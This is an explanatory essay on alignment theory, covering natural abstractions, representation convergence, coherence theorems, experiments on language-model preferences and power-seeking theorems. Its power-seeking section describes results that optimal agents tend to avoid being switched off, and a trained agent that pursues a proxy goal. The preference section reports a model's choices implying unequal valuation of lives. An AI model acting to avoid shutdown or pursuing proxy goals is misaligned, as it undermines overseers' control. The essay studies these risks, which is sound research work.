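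The objection is much stronger against tools that read a system's internals than against the world-model theorem. If engineers move a finished program to a different chip, its outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors, so any theorem about its behaviour still applies. But a probe that reads lists of numbers would not work on a chip that stored no such lists.

This objection still has some force against the theorem's bridge. The tester has to ask the agent thousands of questions from the same starting point, so that earlier questions don't affect later answers. That is easy with ordinary software, which the tester can copy or reset. An analogue chip whose behaviour depended on the quirks of its components might be impossible to copy exactly, and each question might change it slightly. The theorem would still hold for an agent on such a chip, but it would be much harder to use.

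The theorem also needs a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. The theorem allows an agent to learn or even rewrite its own code, because a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. But it must be clear which outputs are the agent's actions. If a system spread across many machines and kept recruiting other programs, people could disagree about where it ended, and each choice of boundary would define a different agent and environment.

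No theory can avoid every assumption of this kind. Even Solomonoff induction, which ignores hardware, needs a reference machine. Whether an assumption is worth dropping depends on how likely it is to fail before people need the result. The leading systems still run on graphics processors and similar chips, so a result that held for a new network structure but not for a new substrate could remain useful for a long time.

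## Natural abstractions: do differently built systems learn the same concepts?

The world-model theorem describes what an agent can do, while research on natural abstractions describes what an agent observes, so both avoid assumptions about the agent's internals. Natural abstractions researchers argue that some summaries of the world suit any observer, so a transformer, a human brain and a machine nobody has designed yet should all learn them.

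### Gas in a box

John Wentworth's main example is a gas in a closed box. Its molecules keep colliding, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about how they are moving. If an observer's error grows tenfold at each collision, an error of one part in 10²⁰ becomes as large as the true value after 20 collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second.

Even a superintelligence would start with some error in its knowledge of the gas, so it would soon lose track of everything except what the collisions leave unchanged: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. From then on, no observer can predict the gas better than by using the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for how molecular speeds vary at a given temperature. This explanation is almost entirely about the gas, so it applies however the observer's mind works.

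Some critics reply that theorists make choices even with gases. For example, the entropy they calculate depends on how finely they divide the possible states of the molecules. But a finer division only adds a constant to the entropy and does not change the energy, the number of molecules or the volume. The objection that gases are a special case is harder to answer, since nobody has shown that concepts such as "tree" or "promise" arise in the same way.

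Wentworth's Telephone Theorem generalises the example. Its name comes from the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version that reaches player *n*. Each player hears only the previous player's version, so nobody can add information about the original:

I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. It never rises along the line of players and can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. Far enough down the line, players lose almost no information at each step, and they must conserve any that remains, as the gas conserves energy.

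Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" and each player mishears it 1% of the time. The chance that the message is still right is about 91% after 10 players, 57% after 100, and 50% after 500, which is no better than guessing. If the players never mistake which language the message is in, the last player will still know the language, however long the line is.

The theorem does not specify how long the line must be before the answer is lost, though. If players misheard only one message in a million, the answer would still be right 99.9% of the time after 1,000 players. It would eventually disappear, but anyone 1,000 players down the line would still have good reason to pay attention to it.

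### When one mind's concept translates into another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one mind can be sure that another mind's concepts contain the information in its own. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two things, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated chunks of the gas. To explain why the chunks resemble each other, each reasoner adds a variable that neither observes directly, called a latent. Alice's latent, Λ, might be the temperature.

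Her latent is natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk, and once Alice knows that reading, she can learn nothing more about one chunk from the positions of the molecules in the other.

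The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide this part of the world into the same X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about them, and that Bob's latent also mediates between X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about everything else. Under these conditions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part holds because Bob's latent accounts for everything the two chunks have in common. That includes the temperature, because it can be worked out from either chunk alone, so Bob's latent must determine it.

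For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself, the complete state of one chunk, as his latent. This mediates trivially, since someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. For the guarantee to cover this choice, Alice must be able to work out her latent from X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so she must also be able to work it out from X₂, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

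The guarantee can be weak. It holds for this version of Bob even though he has no concept of temperature, only a vast list of positions and velocities from which someone could calculate it. His latent could even be an encrypted record of the temperature. Alice's latent would still be a function of his, but she couldn't compute that function without the key.

Wentworth and Lorell expect real minds to be more helpful. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates, so a system with limited capacity to pass on information has a reason to store something close to it. They present this as an intuition and have not proved it.

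### A coin of unknown bias

Real concepts rarely meet either condition exactly. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of flips of the same coin, whose bias (its probability of landing heads) is unknown. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly, but how closely redundancy holds depends on the size of the batches.

For a coin with bias *p*, an estimate from *n* flips has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the coin is roughly fair, that is about 0.016 for 1,000 flips and 0.16 for 10. If two people each flip the coin 1,000 times and round their estimates to the nearest tenth, both will get 0.5 more than 99% of the time. With 10 flips each, they will get the same figure only about 18% of the time. Redundancy fails with 10 flips because neither person's batch determines the bias even roughly.

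Rounding also makes the mediation imperfect. Two large batches each show roughly where the bias lies *within* its tenth, and the rounded figure leaves this out.

Wentworth and Lorell measure these failures in bits and prove that the translation error is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In their simpler example, Alice's variable is which side of the coin came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen only the other batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

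The same calculation for batches of 10 gives 0.52 bits and a bound of 1.04 bits. A question with two possible answers has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the bound guarantees nothing for batches this small. In general, a useful natural latent exists only where separate parts of the world each contain plenty of evidence about the same thing, and many systems have no such latent.

### Whether trained networks agree

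Wentworth and Lorell say that minds already largely converge in practice. Some of their evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives.

A network represents each image or sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each network uses its own coordinates, so you can't directly compare one network's vectors with another's. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items have similar vectors within each network. For every item, they found the *k* others with the closest vectors in each network, then measured the share of these neighbours that the two networks had in common. With 1,024 items and *k* set to 10, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

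"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared 78 vision models that differed in structure, objective and training data. Models that did better on a range of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another. The paper also compared vision models given images from Wikipedia with language models given the images' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to images that the vision models also represented as similar. The paper suggests this happens because images and text both come from the same world, and few ways of representing that world can serve many tasks at once. It acknowledges that differences between senses may limit convergence, since touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

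*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of this trend was a statistical artefact. On some measures, unrelated networks appear more alike when their vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck. Both effects raise the scores of larger networks, which have more dimensions and more layers.

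To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the images, reran the comparison each time, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall pattern of similarities. On one such measure, linear CKA, the correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. As language ability increased, the models became more alike in which items are close together, but not in how close they are.

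In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement between networks extends beyond neighbours. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all 1,024 items with the least total length, and checked which links two networks had in common. All 204 pairs agreed more than chance would explain, and larger models generally agreed more. They then also required the lengths of shared links to match, and a 10% mismatch reduced a link's value by about 60%. Only 35% of the agreement remained under this stricter test.

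This is weaker evidence of large-scale agreement than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree, so the two kinds of score were bound to be related. Their correlation across the 204 pairs was 0.97.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises a bigger problem: 1,024 items are too few. In so small a collection, a photograph of a car may have only a handful of other cars for neighbours, so both networks pick those. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement stayed stable only when they counted the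 nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, which tests for broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also tried richer captions, in case ordinary ones left out too much of the picture. Longer captions helped, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Newer language models also didn't follow the original trend when the team measured the models' ability with tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Language and vision models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently.

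Neither result is strong evidence against Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which requires two minds to make the same predictions about the same observations. A model of captions and a model of photographs don't meet that condition. Networks trained on the same kind of data agree far better, and pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. The results are evidence against the broader hope that any capable system will learn human concepts in detail, whatever data it learns from.

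This evidence also has limited bearing on architecture. The 204 pairs combine 12 language models with 17 vision models, but all of them are transformers, so they differ mainly in the data they learned from. Most of this research also covers systems that learn from fixed collections of images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models (2026)* describes the extension of this research to systems that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored.

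In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues tested agreement between text models another way, by translating one model's vectors into another's. They trained the translator without any matching pairs, so that its output looked like typical vectors of the second model and translating back recovered the original. This can work only if both models arrange texts in much the same pattern, and it worked well even between models with different designs and training data. Koepke and colleagues consider such results limited because they don't extend to large, realistic collections of images and text. But for text alone, the results are good evidence that models share more than broad categories.

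### Interpretability on other architectures

Researchers have found better evidence about architecture by applying interpretability tools made for transformers to other kinds of networks. The main alternatives to transformers are recurrent networks such as RWKV and state-space models such as Mamba. A transformer can access every earlier word, whereas these networks process one word at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size.

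Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried three such tools on Mamba and RWKV in 2024. The first changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity. The second reads the model's provisional guess at the next word from its middle layers. The third uses probes to recover the right answer from a model trained to give wrong ones. Most of the tools worked, and using the running summary can improve some of them.

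Junxuan Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the activity of a transformer and a Mamba model into interpretable features, and found that most features in one had a close match in the other. Both models also had an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues a repeated phrase by looking up what came next the first time. The two circuits had a similar structure, but Mamba stored information about each word one position later than the transformer did.

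Wentworth thought the switch from image networks to transformers had forced Chris Olah's team to start over, and he expected the next change of architecture to do the same. This was too pessimistic for the change from transformers to Mamba. Researchers kept their tools and most of their catalogue of features, but had to work out again how the network moves information around. The switch to transformers had also replaced images with text, so Olah's team would have met new concepts even if the architecture had stayed the same.

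The same evidence supports Wentworth's own hypothesis, because differently built networks trained on similar text learned similar features. But all of them learned by gradient descent to predict the next word. Nobody has run a comparable test on a capable system that learns by a quite different rule.

### Predicting a network's internal pattern from its data

Researchers who study belief-state geometry calculate in advance what a network should represent. Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C, and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can express a belief about the current state as three probabilities that add up to one. Each such belief is a point in a triangle with A, B and C at its corners.

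An observer with no information starts at the centre, with a probability of one third for each state. If state A emits a certain symbol 80% of the time and the other two states each emit it 10% of the time, seeing that symbol moves the belief to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, close to corner A. The machine may then change state, which pulls the belief part of the way back. For some machines, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Anyone who knows how the machine works can draw this figure without knowing what kind of system will do the predicting.

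In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from such machines, without showing them the hidden states. They then found a linear map from the networks' internal activity to the triangle, and it reproduced the fractal. The transformers also had distinct representations for beliefs that imply the same next symbol but differ about later ones, although their training rewarded them only for predicting the next symbol.

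The transformer's design distorts the pattern in its early layers. An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, starting each update from the result of the last. An attention layer handles all the earlier symbols at once and adds up their contributions, so a single layer can't carry out these updates exactly. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues altered the update equations to allow for this limit. They could then predict the distorted pattern that appears after the first attention layer and how much attention the layer gives to each earlier symbol. In deeper networks, later layers brought the pattern closer to the ideal one.

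Researchers therefore used a theory of the data to work out which pattern to look for, and a theory of the transformer to predict what form it would take at each stage. If engineers replaced the transformer, researchers would keep the first theory and rewrite the second. Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai reported early evidence for this in a 2025 paper. They found that transformers and recurrent networks trained on the same sequences arranged them in largely the same way.

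These researchers chose the hidden machines, so they knew the right answer beforehand. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary English or can draw the corresponding figure.

Belief states also aren't usually natural latents. They satisfy the mediation condition, because they contain everything in the past that helps predict the future. But they usually fail the redundancy condition, because someone who sees only the future generally can't work out what an observer believed beforehand. These experiments are therefore good evidence that the structure of the data shapes what different networks learn, but much weaker evidence for natural latents in particular.

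### Shared data and shared biases

Some critics argue that today's networks might learn the same concepts simply because they are trained on similar human data in similar ways. They learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and people mostly point them at things of human size. The networks also share inductive biases, such as a preference for simple, smooth functions. A system trained only on simulations of quantum particles or protein folding might develop concepts with no human counterpart.

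Defenders can accept much of this, since natural abstraction predicts agreement only between minds that observe much the same things. They could add that a system trained on every kind of data at once should learn the human concepts along with the others. The critics answer that even this data would come from instruments that people designed, and that physicists still use different theories at different scales, and these theories don't always fit together smoothly.

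Developers mainly need to know whether future AI will keep learning from human data. If it does, it will probably learn most human concepts for the reason the critics give, even if Wentworth's explanation is wrong. But developers could stop training AI on human data. A system that gathered its own observations with its own instruments might drift away from human concepts, and the critics' explanation gives no reason to think it wouldn't.

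Shared inductive biases are a more serious alternative to Wentworth's view, because they would explain the agreement without appealing to the structure of the world. The comparisons between transformers and Mamba rule out biases peculiar to attention, but not those that come from gradient descent. The data clearly matter too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* considers it quite unlikely that the models and their capacity alone could fully explain the agreement, since each representation depends on both the model and the data it is given. The paper also reports no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

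*The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* objects on philosophical grounds that two networks with similar internal structures need not represent the same thing, or anything real. For instance, both might have learned the same spurious correlation. To find out what a feature represents, researchers have to look at how the network uses it in a task, as well as how it resembles features in other networks.

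### Humour and other concepts that depend on the mind

A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update accepts that natural abstractions exist but thinks they leave out many of the concepts that matter most for alignment. Concepts such as love and humour may come naturally to people because of how human minds are built, but much less naturally to an AI.

An obvious reply is that people are part of the world an AI observes. A language model has to predict which jokes people will laugh at, so it needs some concept of what people find funny, even if it finds nothing funny itself. This reply works for humour as it is now, but the commenter's deeper worry is about how human values would develop as people learned more and reflected on them, which may also depend on how human minds are built. Past behaviour contains less evidence about that, because people have written billions of sentences about what they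 find funny today and almost none about what they would value after a thousand years of reflection.

Another commenter thinks the form of a concept may depend on the mind even when its content doesn't. Wentworth asks why people draw so many technical subjects as boxes joined by lines, and whether this reflects how the world is organised. The commenter suggests that people use such diagrams because they can't follow many interacting causes at once. For example, chemists can calculate that methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, but nobody draws a diagram of why, because it would need too many arrows. A mind with a larger working memory might find such a diagram natural.

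Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published the most detailed critique of the agenda in 2023. They argued that the agenda's theorems did not support its central claim, that different minds will learn the same abstractions. The Telephone Theorem, for instance, concerns the limit of infinite distance and has little bearing on the finite distances at which people and machines observe things. They also found gaps in the formal definitions and few experiments.

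Wentworth and Lorell have since answered part of this with a 2025 theorem that applies to finite systems and has an explicit error bound. The theorem still concerns what someone *could* compute from Bob's latent, not what a learning system will come to represent. Even for the gas, Wentworth says natural latents might identify which variables belong in the gas laws but reveal little about the laws themselves.

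### How natural latents do on the five tests

The theorem passes the scope test because it covers any two systems with probabilistic models that meet its conditions, whatever the systems are made of. However, Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and the theorem doesn't specify how. The choice matters because the error bound worsens as the number of parts grows. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell expect a much better bound from treating the rolls as two batches of 500 than from treating each roll separately.

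The theorem fits the temperature of a gas well, but we don't know how well it fits most of the concepts that people would want an AI to share. Its requirement that both minds make the same predictions may also become harder to meet as AI improves. For example, a system that understood a disease far better than any doctor would predict its course differently. The theorem would then apply only to the parts of the world that people already predict about as well as the system does.

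The theorem is unusually tolerant, for such a general result, of conditions that hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove a limit on how far the translation can go wrong in that case, but the small batches of coin flips show how quickly this guarantee can become useless.

The theorem rules out a Bob whose latent fully explains how the two chunks of gas are related but doesn't determine the temperature. Alignment researchers need more than this, because a system can have the information behind a human concept without using it in its plans or goals.

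The bridge from the theorem to real networks is the weakest part, because the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it. Researchers find concepts with sparse autoencoders and probes, which they developed without the theorem. Belief-state geometry has a better bridge because it gives researchers a definite pattern to look for, though so far only for data generated by machines they designed themselves.

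Critics should take the hypothesis more seriously if theorists predicted which variables a good predictor of a physical system would represent, and then found those variables in systems that learn in quite different ways, including one that doesn't use gradient descent. The evidence would be stronger still if the data came from a simulation with no human categories in it, because then neither human writing nor a shared learning rule could explain the result.

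Defenders of natural abstractions should lose confidence if theorists had shown that a natural latent exists for some data, two systems predicted that data equally well, and nobody could find the latent in one of them by any practical method. The theorem would still be true, because it guarantees only that a translation exists. But researchers could no longer expect to find human concepts in a new kind of AI merely because it understands the same world.

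## Agent foundations: do theorems about ideal agents describe trained systems?

A system could share every human concept and still act in ways people would hate. To predict how it will act, researchers in agent foundations rely on two families of theorems that are stated without reference to architecture. Coherence theorems are about when an agent's preferences are consistent enough for it to count as pursuing a goal. Power-seeking theorems are about what agents with very different goals would all do.

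### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, a trader can swap it a cherry for the apple and $1, then a banana for the cherry and $1, then the original apple for the banana and $1. The agent has lost $3, and after 100 rounds it will have lost $300. Economists call this a money pump, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains it with a similar fruit example.

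The traditional argument is that a very capable AI wouldn't let anyone exploit it like this, so its preferences would be consistent, so it would maximise expected utility. The last step needs a representation theorem, the usual kind of coherence theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard one in the 1940s. It is about lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

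- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y, if the other 70% is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

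An agent meets all four axioms if and only if someone can assign a number *u* to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average *u*. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the agent is indifferent between a week in Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then Rome gets 0.7. Continuity guarantees such a percentage for every outcome. Independence lets us replace Rome with the equivalent gamble inside any larger lottery, so every choice reduces to comparing two chances of the best outcome.

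### What the theorem leaves open

In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected to the traditional argument on the grounds that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises one, and no trader can exploit it because it never trades. So an agent can be coherent without having anything we would normally call a goal.

Shah's example works because the theorem doesn't specify what an outcome is. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, such as having an apple and $97, the fruit-swapping agent has wasted its money. But if an outcome is a whole history, the agent may enjoy swapping fruit and have bought three swaps for $3.

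Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that agents, and the processes that create them, are under pressure to become more coherent. Other defenders argue that training can apply this pressure, because developers who train an AI by trial and error usually score its results. A system that makes circular trades gets worse results, so training would tend to remove that behavior.

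Shah agrees that people will probably build AI systems with goals, and objects only to deriving this from the theorem. The replies support him on that point because they rely on an assumption about how developers train AI, namely that the learning process selects for results. This assumption gives the argument content but makes it less general. Evolution and reinforcement learning both select for results, but training a network to predict text does so much less directly.

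The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People often cite theorems as proof that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Thornley found that none of the cited theorems proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. The Dutch book theorems are, but they concern the consistency of beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

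Thornley mainly doubts completeness. You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

A money pump can exploit gaps too. An agent with the egg might swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg with a small scratch, which is strictly worse than what it had. But the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this rule never forces it to act against a preference.

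In the comments, a critic offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley said was missing. If an agent has a price for every swap, and no sequence of swaps can pump money from it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles is much weaker than proving that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic also acknowledged that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. In another reply, in 2023, Wentworth and Lorell argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences could often do better by committing in advance to certain trades, and that enough of these commitments would fill the gaps.

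That is a plausible pressure towards completeness, but it again depends on what the agent can do and what its developers reward. Capable agents that never maximise a utility function are mathematically possible, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether trained systems maximise one.

### The preferences of language models

The best-known experiment is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. The set contained 500 outcomes, and the team asked each question in both orders. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the formula

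P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

matched the choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility one point higher than *y* and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

More capable models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random between each pair. The larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average value of their outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

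These results are striking, but a system can choose consistently without wanting anything. A program that always picks the option later in the alphabet never produces a cycle. Greater knowledge also reduces cycles. A model that knows the populations of American cities will rank them by size consistently without wanting any city to be large. So the fall in cycles could mean that models are becoming more like ideal agents, or that they are becoming better judges.

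In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), the choices mattered slightly more because the 20 models had to do the task they chose. Cycles again became rarer as capability rose. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 when models chose between questions to answer. When they chose between tasks from different occupations, the trend faded once the team excluded models that tended to favour an option because of its position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports highly consistent investment choices, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1. But the models did not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option shouldn't change the relative odds of choosing the other two.

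Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They rewrote statements from Mazeika's set in seven versions, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. The table shows how often the models' choices kept the right order across all seven versions.

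| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was not the most coherent, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tend to be more coherent. But the measure is crude, because one small dip counts as a failure, while a model that ignored the improvements would produce a flat line and pass. The test also covered only three models from one family. The effect of reasoning is clearer, since reasoning improved coherence at every size. This suggests that coherence depends partly on how a model reaches an answer, and not only on what it has learned to value.

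A model's choices could also be inconsistent because it switches between several rankings, each consistent on its own. Suppose it uses the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

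Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking. They estimated that Gemma 4 31B used one ranking for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. Some models' answers to factual questions also required several rankings. For example, it took more than four to account for Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which isotopes have longer half-lives. Because these questions are factual, some of the rankings probably reflect different ways of guessing rather than different values.

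They also claim that random noise around a single ranking can't explain the inconsistencies. Their test is less decisive against Mazeika's model than they suggest, because it assumes equal noise for every item. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. A will beat B 92% of the time but beat C, which ranks below B, only 59% of the time. The test would count this as a violation, although the items have one ranking and no cycle. A real cycle like the one with the athlete does contradict Mazeika's model. But all seven of these language models are fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues expected small models to have more cycles.

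### Preferences that don't motivate

An ideal agent uses the same utilities whatever it is doing. If it ranks one outcome above another in a survey, it should also work harder for that outcome, provided the extra effort has little downside. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models do this. They first repeated the survey and correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, so the models had consistent rankings.

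Each model then wrote an essay, a grant abstract or an incident report, or translated a text, as an entry in a competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was near either the top or the bottom of the model's own ranking. Judges who couldn't see the prompt preferred the entries written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

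The models had room to improve, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the models to do well. The prize also affected them. They wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. A model might still doubt that any sponsor exists, so an experiment with real consequences would be more convincing. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models gave donation advice that matched their own preferences. The utilities therefore seem to predict what models choose and recommend, but not how hard they work.

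Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem when models judge what *other people* want. If a model says that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also say that the person would be indifferent between the first item and the second item plus $10. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. This is only weak evidence about models' own goals, but it is another case in which coherence on one kind of question did not carry over to related ones.

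Coherence theorems therefore partly fit today's language models. The more capable models come close to meeting the theorems' conditions when they choose between short descriptions, but they don't behave like an agent with one utility function across different kinds of task. No theorem establishes how closely a model must meet the conditions for the traditional conclusions about dangerous AI to follow.

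### What most goals have in common

Even a perfectly coherent agent could have any goal, so coherence doesn't show that AI would be dangerous. Power-seeking theorems are meant to supply the missing argument. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Shah, proved that for most goals it is optimal to keep options open, which often means staying switched on.

Suppose a robot reaches a junction. If it turns left, it switches off for good. If it turns right, it can reach any of three other final states. Its reward depends only on which final state it ends up in. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states, and each is a different reward function. The highest reward is on the right in 18 of them, so an optimal robot turns right for three-quarters of the reward functions, although none of them refers to survival.

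Turner and colleagues define the power of a position roughly as the average reward an optimal agent could get from there, across many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the three states on the right is worth 0.75. Their general theorem covers any finite environment in which one choice leads to a copy of all the options another choice offers, plus others. In such an environment, for any reward function, at least half of the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour the choice with more options.

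The proof requires rewards to depend on states of the world. Suppose rewards could instead depend on the robot's complete history of commands, and the robot could keep issuing commands that had no effect after it was off. Both turns would then lead to equally many histories, and the tendency would disappear. Turner's theorem rules out much that the coherence theorems allow, but only by assuming an answer to Shah's question about what counts as an outcome.

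The 2021 theorem also assumes that the agent is optimal, which trained systems are not. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from any outcome to others. Suppose the robot at the junction tosses a coin to choose between its two best final states instead of always going to the best. For half of the 24 reward functions, being switched off is not among the best two, so the robot always turns right. For the other half, it is equally likely to turn either way, so none of the 24 makes it favour turning left.

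In the 2022 result, the decision-maker can be a whole training process. The settings are then the rewards developers choose, and the outcome is what the trained agent does. If developers could train an agent to reach any of many places outside a room but only a few inside it, most choices of reward would produce an agent that leaves the room.

### Turner's warning

In 2023 Turner wrote that he still endorsed the 2022 paper but fantasised about retracting the 2021 one. He complained that people keep discussing optimal policies because they know how to formalise them, even though the behaviour of trained policies is what matters and nobody knows how to reason about it properly. He thought his own results had contributed to this misplaced emphasis. He had also seen a conference talk cite his retargetability results as proof that most reward functions encourage power-seeking, which he said he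 had not shown for actual trained systems.

His explanation is that reward is not usually a trained agent's goal. The training algorithm uses reward only to adjust the network, so the network can learn a different goal that earned the same rewards during training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent often went to the corner anyway. A theorem about the optimal policy for "get the cheese" would be a poor description of that agent's behavior.

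The 2021 theorem therefore fails the fit test, because its central assumption is false of trained systems. The 2022 theorem is much more likely to fit them, but nobody has a practical way to check that the training of a large model is retargetable in the required sense. Both theorems also count reward functions, and developers don't choose theirs at random, so even if 18 out of 24 reward functions favour turning right, a particular company's robot isn't necessarily 75% likely to turn right.

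### Does agent-like behaviour require an agent inside?

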